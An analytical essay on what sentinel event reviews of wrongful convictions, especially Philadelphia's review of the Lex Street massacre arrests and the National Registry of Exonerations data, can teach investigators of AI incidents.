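# What reviews of wrongful convictions can teach the investigation of AI incidents

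## Two ways to review a serious error

A sentinel event review is a voluntary, non-punitive review of a serious error by all the organizations involved, done to prevent a repeat. The error, or sentinel event, is a bad outcome that signals weaknesses in the system that produced it. Hospitals review wrong-patient operations this way, and aviation investigators take a similar approach to crashes. In *Sentinel Events Initiative* (2013), the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, asked whether police, prosecutors and courts could do the same, with wrongful convictions as the main example. Wrongful convictions usually come to light through an exoneration, the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence.

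Some AI developers have begun to publish investigations of their models' misbehavior, but they have no settled method for investigating it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the existing schemes for defining, monitoring, reporting and analyzing AI incidents. It found little consistency among them and concluded that incident analysis "remains nascent". Criminal justice began examining its errors earlier, and has a few completed reviews, a large register of known errors and a body of research on investigations that went wrong. How much of this can someone investigating an AI incident use?

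### The person and the system

Every review starts from some view of where errors come from. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished two such views. Under the person-based approach, reviewers trace the unsafe acts of people at the "sharp end", such as the nurse or surgeon in direct contact with the patient, to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. The remedies are posters, extra written procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. Under the system-based approach, reviewers assume that people will err even in the best organizations. They treat the error as a consequence of working conditions, and examine those conditions and the defenses that should have stopped the error from doing harm.

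Reason called unsafe acts active failures. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are problems that already existed, such as understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow. They arise from decisions by designers and managers, and may lie dormant for years until an active failure combines with them. Reason pictured each defense as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

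Reason admits that people find it more satisfying to blame a person than an institution, and that managers have an interest in separating a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility. But he objects that most errors are not blameworthy, and cites an estimate that some 90 percent of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. The legal scholars Hollway and Grunwald (2019), in *Applying Sentinel Event Reviews to Policing*, repeat the figure for aviation errors in general, which is more than Reason's sentence supports. Reason's other objection does not depend on the figure. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so removing one person leaves those circumstances in place for the next.

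In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, the aviation safety researcher Sidney Dekker traces this idea to a 1947 study of wartime cockpits by Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones. Pilots confused the flap handle with the landing-gear handle because the two looked and felt alike and were close together. Fitts and Jones treated "pilot error" as the start of the inquiry rather than its conclusion.

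Dekker's modern example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after leaving Miami when oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire. The crash killed 110 people. Employees of a maintenance contractor had loaded the generators without shipping caps, and prosecutors charged them. Their work card required a cap on any generator that was not "expended". The generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, though many could still fire. Several of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from English instructions, and there were no caps in Miami to install.

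A magazine editor defended the prosecution, arguing that workers need some fear of the courts to do the job properly. Dekker answers that fear stops people from taking bad news to the boss, and that safety systems depend on that news. He calls the belief that an organization can punish and learn at the same time "a complete illusion". Most other advocates of system-based review do not go that far.

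### Root cause analysis and the five whys

Investigators use root cause analysis to work out what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again, tracing causes back beyond the last person to act. Peerally, Carr and colleagues point out in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2016) that the name covers a range of tools rather than one technique. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) sets out a detailed version for hospitals.

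A root cause analysis calls for a team of four to six people, including one who does not know the process under review. The team interviews the people involved in the event but excludes them as members, since they might steer the review away from their own part in it. Work starts within 72 hours and should take no more than 30 to 45 days. The team draws a timeline, visits the place and examines the equipment. It then compares what happened with what should have happened, and asks why each deviation occurred. The answers are contributing causes: acts, omissions or conditions that helped the error to happen or to go uncorrected. "Human error" does not qualify as a root cause. If a well-trained person in ordinary surroundings made the mistake, something in those surroundings made it easier, and another person can make it again.

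The Foundation also wants teams to study near misses, which are errors caught before they did their full harm. Near misses occur 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they foreshadow, so an organization that waits for an injury before investigating misses most of the available evidence.

A popular way to trace causes is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota's production system. Reviewers ask why an error happened, then ask why about each answer, five times in all. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) gives the example of a hospital patient who receives another patient's medicine because nobody checked the wristband. Nobody checked it because it was missing, and it was missing because the unit's printer was broken. The printer was broken because a label had jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was poorly designed.

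Card uses the example to argue that reviewers should abandon the tool. A second team could start from the same event and find that patients with similar names shared a room. Nobody had moved them because there were too few nurses, a norovirus outbreak had caused the shortage, and the outbreak had spread because staff skipped slow infection-control steps in a culture of getting the job done. Both chains are sound, but they lead to different fixes. Card's branching tree of the same incident had 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, whereas a single chain of whys would have produced one target for action.

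The last "why" is also not always the best place to act. A barcode reader that blocks the medicine until the nurse has identified the patient would probably prevent more errors than a better printer. The Foundation makes the five whys optional and tells teams to look for several contributing causes, which answers part of Card's objection, but investigators still have to decide where to stop. Dekker argues that they construct causes rather than find them, because nothing in the evidence shows where the search should end. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* adds that the accident model investigators assume affects both how they investigate and what they find.

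The method's record is mixed. Hollway and Grunwald note that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had carried out more than 7,000 root cause analyses by about 2008. They also note that many scholars credit system-based changes with some of the fall in aviation accidents during the 1970s and 1980s. Card finds little evidence that root cause analysis, as hospitals practice it, improves outcomes. The Foundation concedes that the same events have recurred in hospitals that had already analyzed them, and cites ineffective corrective actions as a reason.

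### Why retraining is a weak repair

A corrective action is a change to rules, tools, staffing or surroundings meant to remove a contributing cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks these actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. It rates training, warnings, new policies and double checks as weaker, and checklists, extra staff and software alerts as intermediate. The stronger actions change the equipment or process so that the error becomes difficult or impossible, as when a hospital buys tubes that fit only the right connector.

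Retraining ranks low because it reaches only the person who erred, so the next person could make the same error. The effects of wider training also fade as staff leave and memories of the event weaken. The Foundation accepts that training is often necessary, but wants every review to yield at least one action of intermediate strength or better. Each action also needs one named person responsible for it, a date, and a measure of whether it happened or worked. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* rank training and system changes in the same order, but they take the ranking from the Foundation, so they don't independently support it.

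Police officers sometimes fire a handgun when they mean to fire a taser. A department can respond by drilling its officers or by buying tasers that do not look and feel like guns. Hollway and Grunwald cite the redesign as the kind of change a system-based review might produce. Fitts and Jones's findings suggested much the same fix for the cockpit handles.

### Two tests for individual accountability

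Reason wanted a "just culture", in which everyone knows which acts deserve blame. The Foundation keeps decisions about blame out of the review. Crimes, patient abuse, substance abuse by staff and deliberately unsafe acts go to another part of the organization, which may punish those responsible. The organization must never use the review team's findings to discipline anyone, because even a suspicion that it had would damage later reviews.

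Hollway and Grunwald suggest a combined approach for policing. They doubt that the assumptions of aviation hold there. A pilot works under detailed rules and is likely to be the first casualty of a crash. Police officers have wide discretion over whom to stop, search and arrest, and there are recent examples of corruption and unjustified force. So the review first looks for causes in the system, presuming good faith, and afterwards asks whether any individual departed from training, policy or practice. If nobody did, sanctions are probably unnecessary. If someone did, two tests apply:

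- The intentionality test: did the person depart from the rules on purpose?
- The substitution test: could a competent colleague with similar training have done the same?

A person who broke a rule by accident needs consoling if a competent colleague might have done the same (the substitution test). A person who broke it on purpose needs coaching if a competent colleague might have done the same, and discipline or dismissal if not. Hollway and Grunwald count four combinations but give no response for the fourth, an accidental departure that a competent colleague would have avoided.

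Suppose a nurse on the unit with the broken printer knew the rule but deliberately gave out medicine without checking wristbands. If competent colleagues on the same unit would have done the same, the nurse should be coached under the tests, and the hospital still needs to fix the printer. The scheme's weakness is that it looks for causes first and then turns to individuals, so a witness who speaks freely in the first stage may face discipline in the second. The Foundation keeps the two separate to avoid this risk.

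### Wrongful convictions as organizational accidents

In the National Institute of Justice's *Mending Justice* (2014), James Doyle, a visiting fellow at the institute, applied the system-based approach to wrongful convictions. He began with an operation on the wrong patient, in which researchers found at least 17 errors. A drape hid the patient's face, staff overlooked conflicting charts, and a resident left after assuming that a senior doctor had ordered the procedure. None of the 17 errors could have caused the operation alone. Doyle calls such an event an organizational accident, in which many people's small errors combine with weaknesses in the system.

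Doyle argues that a wrongful conviction has the same structure. The police put the wrong man in a photo array, and the eyewitness picks him. Investigators overlook alibi records, or a technician's result is distorted in court. The defense lawyer lacks the money or training to look for another explanation, and then the jury and the appeal court also miss the error. Doyle holds "everyone involved, to one degree or another" responsible, either for making a mistake or for failing to catch one. He includes the legislators and funders, who are far from the case but set budgets and caseloads.

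This leads him to distrust repairs confined to one agency. Police, prosecutors and courts do not screen cases independently, because each adapts to what it expects of the others, and a change in one can create a weakness in the next. The trial is a poor source of lessons because a jury that detects a bad investigation returns a "not guilty" verdict without explaining what went wrong.

Deliberate wrongdoing is the hardest case for the argument. In the case behind *Connick v. Thompson*, a prosecutor withheld crime lab results and removed a blood sample from the evidence room. The defendant was sentenced to death, and an appeal later overturned the sentence. Doyle agrees that the prosecutor's choices were wrong, and he would still discipline people who knowingly break settled rules. But a rule already required disclosure, so he also wants reviewers to ask why breaking it looked like a good choice,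 why the defense did not find the evidence, and why detectives stayed silent.

His account of a typical wrongful conviction is a composite, and much of its persuasiveness comes from the analogy with medicine. The National Institute of Justice treated the approach as something to test, and acknowledged that research might find it unworkable or ineffective in criminal justice.

### What counts as an AI incident

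An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though some definitions also include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm, and the laws that require developers to report incidents use narrower categories. The definition determines which events an investigator sees. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which older high-risk industries routinely collect.

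Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They offer the figure as evidence of gaps in monitoring. It also gives AI companies a reason to care about Dekker's point on fear, since some of those people will be employees reporting bad news to their managers.

Methods for explaining a single incident are few and recent. Simon Mylius has used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a branching diagram like Card's. In 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for incidents involving AI agents, which are AI models that take many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Drawing on research into human error, they sort causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as access to tools,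 and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. They also specify the activity logs an investigator needs to tell which factors apply. Dekker's rule about pilots and mechanics applies here too, so an investigator who finds that the agent misread the request would next ask why it did.

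## The Lex Street review: four innocent men jailed in Philadelphia

The first detailed account of a sentinel event review in an American police department concerns a mass murder in Philadelphia. Police arrested four innocent men, who spent 18 months in jail awaiting trial but were never convicted. The review therefore examined a wrongful incarceration, although Hollway and Grunwald point out that the case had every feature of a wrongful conviction except the verdict.

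### The murders and the wrong arrests

On December 28, 2000, four gunmen entered a row house on Lex Street in West Philadelphia. They made the ten people inside lie face down and opened fire, killing seven and seriously wounding three. It was the worst mass murder in the city's history. The mayor announced a $50,000 reward, and detectives worked around the clock.

Police had few leads. The survivors agreed that the gunmen were four young Black men, but could not identify any of them. A group of young men, including George Porter, one of the dead, had used the house as a base for selling drugs. A survivor, Yvette Long, told police and a reporter that after the first volley one gunman had stepped forward and shot Porter three more times. Police decided that the motive was a dispute over drug territory.

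On January 11, 2001, in her fourth interview with homicide detectives, Long identified Sacon Youk as one of the gunmen. By coincidence, police were interviewing Jermel Lewis at the same time. Lewis knew both Youk and Porter and had not been a suspect, but police now began to interrogate him. He soon confessed and named Youk, Hezekiah Thomas and Quiante Perrin as accomplices. His confession matched Long's description of what Youk had done. The guns he described did not match the cartridges at the scene, but police were certain they had the killers. The head of the homicide unit at the District Attorney's Office immediately negotiated a plea deal under which Lewis would testify against the others and would not face the death penalty.

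Pennsylvania law did not allow a murder charge based solely on a co-defendant's testimony, so prosecutors first charged Thomas and Perrin with lesser crimes. Long met the lead prosecutor the day before the preliminary hearing. At the hearing she identified both men, and prosecutors raised the charges to murder. Lewis had already named Thomas and Perrin in his confession, so Long's later identifications may not have been independent of it. Nobody suggested that she acted in bad faith.

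By then Shihean Black had also confessed to the murders, on February 1, 2001, three weeks after Lewis did. He confessed again on February 28, when police presented evidence that a gun in his possession had been at Lex Street. Police thought these confessions too unreliable to replace Lewis's. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2003), a student newspaper, they had dismissed Black as a suicidal man trying to get onto death row. They did begin to investigate him, and witnesses and ballistic evidence eventually linked him and three others to the murders. Prosecutors did not tell the first four defendants about this investigation for more than a year.

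The trial did not start on June 4, 2002, as planned, and a newspaper reporter began asking why. Four days later she revealed that police knew of another possible gunman. The prosecutor obtained a 30-day delay, but on July 9 the judge refused a second one. The District Attorney's Office dropped all charges the next day. Police then sought Black, Bruce Veney and the brothers Dawud and Khalid Faruqi. Black and Veney confessed, and a court convicted the Faruqis. The motive turned out to be a dispute over a car that Porter had sold to Black. When it broke down, Porter refused to undo the sale.

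While the wrong men were in jail, the real killers were free, and investigators linked Black to two later shootings. The city agreed to pay the four men $1.9 million, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Settlement reached in case of detainees in 'Lex Street Massacre'* (2003), which mistakenly refers to their "convictions". The District Attorney's Office reassigned the head of its homicide division. Some people blamed the detectives and others the prosecutors, but for 13 years nobody carried out a joint review of how the whole system had failed.

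### Why the agencies chose an old case

The opportunity for the review came in 2014, when the federal National Institute of Justice picked teams in Philadelphia, Milwaukee and Baltimore to test whether criminal justice agencies could complete a sentinel event review at all. The sites received minor logistical help and no money, according to the institute's *Testing a Concept and Beyond* (2015).

The Philadelphia agencies had three reasons for choosing the Lex Street case. First, the lawsuits were over, so people had less to fear from speaking openly, even though no law protected what they told a review. Second, everyone accepted that an error had occurred. Third, every agency could see its own part in the error. The police had relied on Lewis's confession and Long's identifications. Prosecutors had pressed the case while police were investigating other suspects. The court had let prosecutors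 withhold evidence long past the normal deadlines. The defense lawyers could not convince anyone that their clients were innocent.

All three pilot sites chose old cases. *Paving the Way* (Browning, Feucht and colleagues, 2015) lists the drawbacks: records disappear, memories fade, and agencies may already have changed the practices at fault. In Philadelphia, some documents no longer existed and key people had retired or died. Some members of the pilot teams wanted to review a more recent case next time.

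Hollway and Grunwald think the delay was useful for research. The agencies had already spent 13 years able to learn from the case by their usual methods, so a useful reform that first appeared in the review is some evidence that those methods had failed to produce it. The comparison is rough, because people also learned more about false confessions and checklists during those years.

### Thirteen reviewers and a neutral moderator

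The review team had 13 members. They came from the police department, the District Attorney's Office and the courts, and included a reporter who had covered the case and three lawyers who had defended one of the eight men arrested in the two investigations. The agencies wanted people who understood homicide cases in detail, people known for working well across agencies that often distrusted each other, and at least one senior manager from each organization who could get reforms adopted.

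The agencies chose the Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, to lead the review. Its director, John Hollway, was the main moderator. The center trained the reviewers, collected the records, built a timeline, ran the interviews and led the discussions. It also drafted the final report, which every agency had to approve.

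The team agreed on three rules at the start. Interviews would be confidential, with no statement attributed to the person who made it. Any published recommendation needed unanimous support, which gave each participating organization a veto. Under the "Direct Connection Rule", each reform had to address a contributing cause the team had found in the Lex Street case, so participants could not use the review to promote unrelated reforms they already favored.

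Sharing records proved harder. The team needed internal documents to understand what people had been thinking in 2001, but no agency would show its own to the others. The team settled on a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which each agency gave its documents only to the moderator or let the moderator select the relevant ones from its files. The moderator kept the originals confidential and gave the team summaries. Agencies still withheld anything protected by an existing legal or ethical duty, such as communications between lawyers and clients.

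This arrangement made the review possible, but it let only the Quattrone Center see the primary documents from every agency. The reviewers had to trust its summaries because they could not check them against another agency's files.

The moderator also had to keep the discussion free of blame. One reviewer helped when he began by admitting that his agency had made mistakes, and others then did the same. But near the end, as the group discussed how detectives could tell true confessions from false ones, one reviewer felt that the others were attacking the detectives. They could not persuade him otherwise, and he did not come back.

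### Interviews designed to resist hindsight

The team used the timeline to decide whom to interview and approached those people through intermediaries they already knew. Twenty people agreed, about half of those invited. Participation was voluntary, even for current employees of the agencies.

Two interviewers from outside the review team conducted each interview. One came from the Quattrone Center, and the other had done the same kind of job as the person being interviewed, but outside Philadelphia. A detective would therefore talk to someone who knew the work and had no power to discipline anyone. Using outsiders also got around the agencies' refusal to let each other's representatives question their employees.

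The interviewers had to find out what each person knew at each moment in the case, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious, an error called hindsight bias. In February 2001, detectives had one confession that fitted an eyewitness's account and another from Black, whom they took to be suicidal. A reader who knows that Black was guilty is likely to think police should have released the four men when he first confessed. A reform that told detectives to believe the right confession would not help the next detective who had to choose between two.

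So interviewers asked open questions and went through events moment by moment, establishing what the person knew and what pressures or beliefs influenced each decision. They expressed sympathy where they could. At the end, they asked what might have helped the person avoid the error, such as more training, a different procedure or help from a supervisor.

Hindsight could mislead the reviewers too. Early on, senior officials would say "it's obvious what went wrong here" before hearing the evidence. The team could test those assumptions against the interviews, but the people interviewed were recalling their state of mind from 13 years earlier, and what they had learned since must have changed some of their memories.

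### Eight contributing causes in four groups

The moderator proposed a list of causes, and the team added, removed and rewrote items until everyone agreed. This took about two hours, and finding objective, non-blaming language for the list took another three. The final list had eight contributing causes in four groups: confessions, eyewitness identifications, media coverage and discovery, the process by which prosecutors give evidence to the defense. Hollway and Grunwald number only the first three causes and present the others in their discussion.

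The first two causes were that the police and the District Attorney's Office accepted Lewis's false confession and discounted Black's true one. The team recommended interviewing methods that are less likely to produce false confessions, changes to interview rooms, and training to help judges and defense lawyers recognize false confessions. It also recommended recording all interrogations, which would have let investigators compare the two men's statements. Before the review began, the police had agreed to record homicide interrogations, but they had not fully implemented the policy by the time the review ended.

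The team went beyond standard practice by recommending that, in every felony case, both the District Attorney's Office and a police employee outside the investigation review any confession before anyone files charges. It also gave prosecutors some of the responsibility for better interrogations, since they can push the police to improve by changing which cases they accept.

The third cause was reliance on Long's identifications. Detectives and a prosecutor interviewed her at least six times, and repeated interviews can plant information in a witness's mind. When the team compared the transcripts, it saw from the changes in her statements how weak the evidence was. The team therefore wanted fewer interviews, and a written comparison whenever a witness gave more than one statement. It also wanted prosecutors to share witness statements with the defense promptly.

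The media did both harm and good. Long's early account to a reporter may have made Lewis's confession look more accurate to police, and the coverage increased the pressure to arrest someone and then to keep the suspects in jail. But a reporter exposed the second investigation, which the defense lawyers could use in their arguments. The team had no authority over the press, so it recommended that the police protect investigators from media pressure and release only the information that public safety requires.

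Several of these proposals were already familiar. Hollway and Grunwald base their argument for the method largely on two less obvious causes, which, to their knowledge, nobody had identified in the 13 years since the error came to light.

### The vacant supervisory post

In the Homicide Division, detectives reported to sergeants, who reported to the lieutenant in charge. The sergeants oversaw investigations day to day. The lieutenant was supposed to be less involved, so as to judge the evidence more objectively when detectives wanted an arrest warrant. The higher ranks were also supposed to shield detectives from political pressure, which was intense after Lex Street.

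A leadership post in the division was empty during the investigation. One of the outside interviewers, with experience of police investigations, was the first to see that this might matter. The reviewers concluded that the case had lacked its usual two layers of supervision. Detectives may have relied too heavily on Lewis's confession and Long's identification because nobody at a distance from the case was checking their work.

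The team recommended that major investigations have two layers of supervision where possible. It also wanted the police and prosecutors to set aside resources for independent review of arrest warrants, and senior officials to stay far enough from high-profile investigations to judge them fairly.

Filling the supervisor's post might not have changed the outcome. The head of the prosecutors' homicide unit was senior and worked for a different agency, but still made a deal with Lewis on the day of the confession. A second supervisor who heard the same summary could have reached the same conclusion. Double checks are among the weaker corrective actions on the National Patient Safety Foundation's scale. This check would be more useful if the supervisor had to examine the evidence that did not fit, such as the cartridges, which did not match Lewis's description of the guns.

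### The oral order that the next judge never heard about

Prosecutors have a legal duty to give the defense evidence that points toward innocence, and Black's confession clearly qualified. Some people in the defense community told interviewers that the District Attorney's Office had broken the law on purpose.

The review found that the lead prosecutor had told the calendar judge, who managed the case before trial, about the exculpatory evidence early on. The prosecutor asked to withhold it temporarily to protect a federal gun investigation into two of the men in the second group. The judge agreed orally, and nobody wrote the order down. When the case moved to a trial judge, the prosecutor did not raise the order, and the new judge, who did not know about it, did not ask whether the reason for it still applied.

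The team proposed that the calendar judge review all existing orders before transferring a case and decide whether to end or change them. It also proposed that the court develop a handover checklist covering every order, written or spoken, and every item the defense has not yet received. It said judges should monitor discovery themselves rather than wait for one side to complain. With a checklist, the trial judge might have learned of the exception and pressed prosecutors to disclose the second investigation.

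The team also recommended open-file discovery, which lets the defense see everything in the investigative file, and a deadline for disclosing exculpatory evidence. Prosecutors would have to hand it over a set number of days after receiving it or a set number of days before trial, whichever came first. A judge could review sensitive material privately and extend the deadline if witnesses or evidence were at risk. Under these rules, a judge might still have allowed some delay in the Lex Street case, but prosecutors would have needed an extension to withhold the evidence past the deadline.

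Hollway and Grunwald claim too much when they present the lost order as the explanation for the non-disclosure. It explains why the trial judge did not ask about the evidence, but not why the prosecutor, who knew about both the evidence and the order, stayed silent as the trial approached. The prosecutor was terminally ill during the review and could not take part, and the team chose not to speculate about his motives. Deliberate concealment therefore remains possible. The checklist is useful either way, because it would give the judge the same information whether or not the prosecutor was honest.

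### What the reviewers could not learn

About half of the people the reviewers invited to an interview declined, including junior and senior police officers with important roles in the investigation. Those who agreed may have been more comfortable with their own conduct, or more critical of someone else's. The reviewers' account of why detectives preferred Lewis's confession to Black's therefore rests on incomplete testimony from the detectives.

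The team also decided not to interview the four jailed men or their families, to avoid adding to their trauma. Hollway and Grunwald acknowledge that the review therefore lacked those perspectives. This gap was especially serious in Lewis's case. They write that the case had none of the usual warning signs of a false confession: Lewis was neither young nor easily led and had no cognitive disability, the questioning took only a few hours, and there was no apparent coercion. They take this as a sign that reviews can find causes researchers have not yet recognized.

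But Lewis had said in 2003 that the confession was coerced, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian. An unnamed source told the same paper that police had used misinformation and coercion, and that Lewis might have been on drugs that day. The allegation is unproven, and the lawsuit ended in a settlement. Still, the review included accounts from the interrogators but not from Lewis, so it was a poor basis for dismissing the allegation.

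Later reporting makes the assumption of good faith look riskier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) compiled allegations against the city's homicide detectives from court documents, public records and interviews. At least 62 people reported that police had isolated them for hours, and 81 said that detectives had fabricated statements or supplied false information. These allegations cover many cases and do not establish what happened to Lewis, but they suggest that reviewers of a Philadelphia confession should ask directly about coercion, including asking the person who confessed.

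The unanimity rule also limited the results. The team dropped several recommendations because someone objected, and edited nearly all the others before publication. The public cannot tell which recommendations the team dropped or who opposed them. The rule probably helped persuade the agencies to take part, but it also let each one remove the proposals it found most uncomfortable.

Hollway moderated the review and then wrote the main account of it with Grunwald, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the account. The confidentiality agreement limits which facts they can publish, and no other agency saw all the documents, so an outsider cannot easily check their version. The same concern came up in the team's next review. Hollway (2021), in *Instilling a Culture of Continuous Learning from Criminal Justice Systems Errors*, reports that when members lost interest during the search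 for causes, staff of the Quattrone Center ended up leading the discussion. One of them said the center's own role needed a check.

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who is affiliated with the center but favors abolishing police and prisons, makes a more basic criticism. She told Klein (2020), in *Connecting the Data*, that the criminal justice system produces injustice by design, so there is no malfunction to correct. On this view, reviews like Lex Street could make a harmful system look more legitimate. Roberts still sees room to work with the center on reducing the harm. She and Hollway largely agree on the narrow question of how to avoid jailing the wrong people. She objects more to any claim that answering it would make the system just.

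### What happened to the recommendations

The Quattrone Center published the review team's findings in December 2015 as the *Report of the Philadelphia Event Review Team on the Lex St. Massacre*. Participants considered the pilot a success. They told Hollway they had learned how the city's justice system worked and had built trust that would make later reviews easier. The agencies made the team permanent, with federal funding.

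There is much less evidence that they carried out the reforms. The clearest test is open-file discovery. The team's second review concerned George Cortez, who received a life sentence for a 2011 murder and was exonerated in 2016, the year his brother confessed. The Quattrone Center's *Report of the Philadelphia Event Review Team on Commonwealth v. George Cortez* (2019) again recommended that the District Attorney's Office adopt open-file discovery. It also called for witness interviews to be recorded on audio or video where practicable. Cortez was prosecuted before the Lex Street review, so the errors in his case do not show that the earlier reforms failed. But the team would have had little reason to ask for open files again in 2019 if prosecutors had already adopted them.

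A senior prosecutor, Carolyn Temin, confirmed that they had not. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Philly agencies grapple with a wrongful conviction*, 2019) that the office was still working toward open-file discovery and that legal issues prevented it from sharing some evidence. The article also reports that the city had made many of the recommended changes, including new rules on showing photographs to witnesses and preserving evidence. Those recommendations came from the Cortez report, however, so the changes are not evidence about the Lex Street review.

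The issue was still unresolved two years later. *Overturning Convictions—and an Era*, a 2021 report by the Philadelphia District Attorney's Office, listed open-file discovery among the projects of the office's conviction integrity unit. That unit re-examines past convictions, so the listing does not establish that people awaiting trial could see their files. According to Temple Law School's *The battle in Philly DA's Office*, the law professor Jules Epstein thought a new file-sharing policy in the report could prevent wrongful convictions "if implemented".

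Hollway's report gives some reasons for the slow progress. Members of the permanent team cited resistance to change and the chain of command in their own agencies, and worried that most of the work would fall on the police and prosecutors. Hollway at one point called staff changes the largest problem in the whole process. After the Lex Street review, the city got a new mayor, police chief and president judge. The District Attorney resigned, an interim one took over, and then a newly elected one replaced the senior staff. The agencies had chosen reviewers senior enough to carry out the reforms, but many of the leaders whose support those reviewers needed had left.

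Browning and colleagues suggest four ways to judge a review: whether it produced recommendations, whether decision-makers received them, whether participants valued the process, and whether it averted similar errors. The Lex Street review did well on the first three, but there is no evidence either way on the fourth. No published figures show whether it reduced wrongful arrests or sped up the release of innocent people. One member of a pilot team warned that a review can go well and still fail in its purpose if nothing changes afterward.

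### Which errors suit this kind of review

Hollway and Grunwald are cautious about generalizing from one case, but they offer five guidelines for choosing an error to review:

- It should be discrete and precisely defined. A particular incident of discrimination is easier to review than the claim that a whole department is racist.
- Everyone taking part should agree that it was an error. People may disagree over whether an intrusive investigative practice was wrong, but not over whether police should jail innocent people.
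- It should be costly, either on its own or because it happens often.
- It should carry little legal risk, because the lawsuits are over or because nobody has grounds to sue. Near misses often qualify.
- It should be complex, with several organizations involved, since a close study of one case takes a great deal of work.

The third and fourth guidelines conflict, as Hollway and Grunwald admit, because the most damaging errors usually attract lawsuits. The Lex Street case met both only because the agencies waited 13 years. Nobody measured what the review cost, but it took many hours from 13 reviewers, some of them senior officials, and more from the moderator.

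Reviewers can also start to disagree about the error after a review begins. In the Cortez case, some team members questioned whether the eyewitness had been wrong. The team then defined the error as a conviction that the prosecutors and the court no longer supported, so the review could continue without everyone agreeing that Cortez was innocent.

Browning and colleagues would also review frequent, low-impact errors that everyone has stopped noticing. They accept that some bad outcomes have a single cause or culprit and reveal little about the system, but those cases are hard to recognize in advance. They would treat an event as a good candidate for review when the participants are too quick to say whose fault it was.

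## The National Registry of Exonerations and what a database of known errors can show

A review of one case can reveal causes that nobody had noticed, but finding out how common those causes are takes a large collection of cases. The main collection for wrongful convictions in the United States is the National Registry of Exonerations, a joint project of three universities. Its staff try to find every exoneration since 1989, write an account of each and code its main features. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, counted 3,797 of these cases, plus 475 older ones that the registry keeps separately.

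### What counts as an exoneration

A case enters the registry when a court has convicted someone and, after a re-examination of the evidence, an authority has lifted every consequence of the conviction. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, this can happen in four ways: an official declaration of innocence, a complete pardon, an acquittal on all related charges, or a dismissal of those charges. The last three count only if they followed new evidence of innocence. Evidence is new if the trial court did not hear it or, after a guilty plea, if the defendant and the court did not know of it at the time. The new evidence does not have to be the official reason for the decision.

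Inclusion in the registry therefore depends on what officials decide. The registry omits anyone whose conviction still stands, however strong the evidence of innocence, and anyone freed before a verdict, such as the four men jailed over Lex Street. But a case can qualify even if the prosecutor dismissed the charges without agreeing that the person was innocent.

Coders look for six contributing factors in each case:

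- False confession: a statement that police treated as an admission of taking part in the crime or being there.
- Mistaken witness identification: at least one witness wrongly identified the person as the offender, or as someone seen in incriminating circumstances.
- Perjury or false accusation: someone else incriminated the person with a lie, under oath or in a similar unsworn statement.
- False or misleading forensic evidence: faulty or misleading expert evidence contributed to the conviction.
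- Inadequate legal defense: the trial lawyer's work was grossly inadequate, whether or not a court ruled that it was.
- Official misconduct: police, prosecutors or other officials significantly abused their authority in a way that contributed to the conviction.

Coders record a factor only when they have positive evidence of it. A missing code can mean that the factor was absent or that nobody documented it, so the registry warns that many of its totals are too low. It is confident, for example, that it has missed many cases of inadequate defense.

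Despite its name, the misconduct code covers a prosecutor's withholding of evidence that points to innocence even when it was unintentional. If a jury had convicted the Lex Street defendants, the prosecutor's silence about the second confession would probably have counted, whatever the motive. But coders do not count an officer's lies to a suspect in custody, or officials' mere incompetence, as misconduct.

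### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The registry's report on 2025 came out in April 2026. The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026) quotes it at length, and Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026) quotes its passage on official misconduct. The table compares the report's figures with those first published in the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and with the totals for all years from Toglia and colleagues.

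| | 2024, as first published | 2024, updated | 2025 | All since 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerations | 147 | 158 | 97 | 3,797 |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 (29%) | 44 (28%) | 39 (40%) | 1,100 (29%) |
| Official misconduct | 104 (71%) | 70% | 70 (72%) | 2,306 (61%) |

The total of 97 is the lowest in the registry's annual reports since 2013. It will rise, as the 2024 total did when staff learned of eleven more cases.

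The forensic share rose from 28 to 40 percent because the number of exonerations fell by more than a third, while the number of forensic cases fell only slightly, from 44 to 39. (The National Registry of Exonerations prints the earlier figure as 29 percent, but 44 of 158 is 28 percent.) The rise therefore doesn't show a sudden problem with laboratories. The registry had counted 43 forensic cases in 2023. The change in share illustrates why the registry tells users to check which set of cases a percentage refers to.

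Most of the 2025 misconduct cases involved more than one kind of misconduct. Officials withheld evidence in 55 cases, tampered with witnesses in 42 and committed perjury in 30. Misconduct this common makes it harder to justify beginning a review by presuming good faith.

Toglia and colleagues add that about 80 percent of the cases since 1989 have more than one contributing factor, with an average of 2.2. That fits Doyle's account of a wrongful conviction as a combination of many errors, though it cannot show whether one factor led to another.

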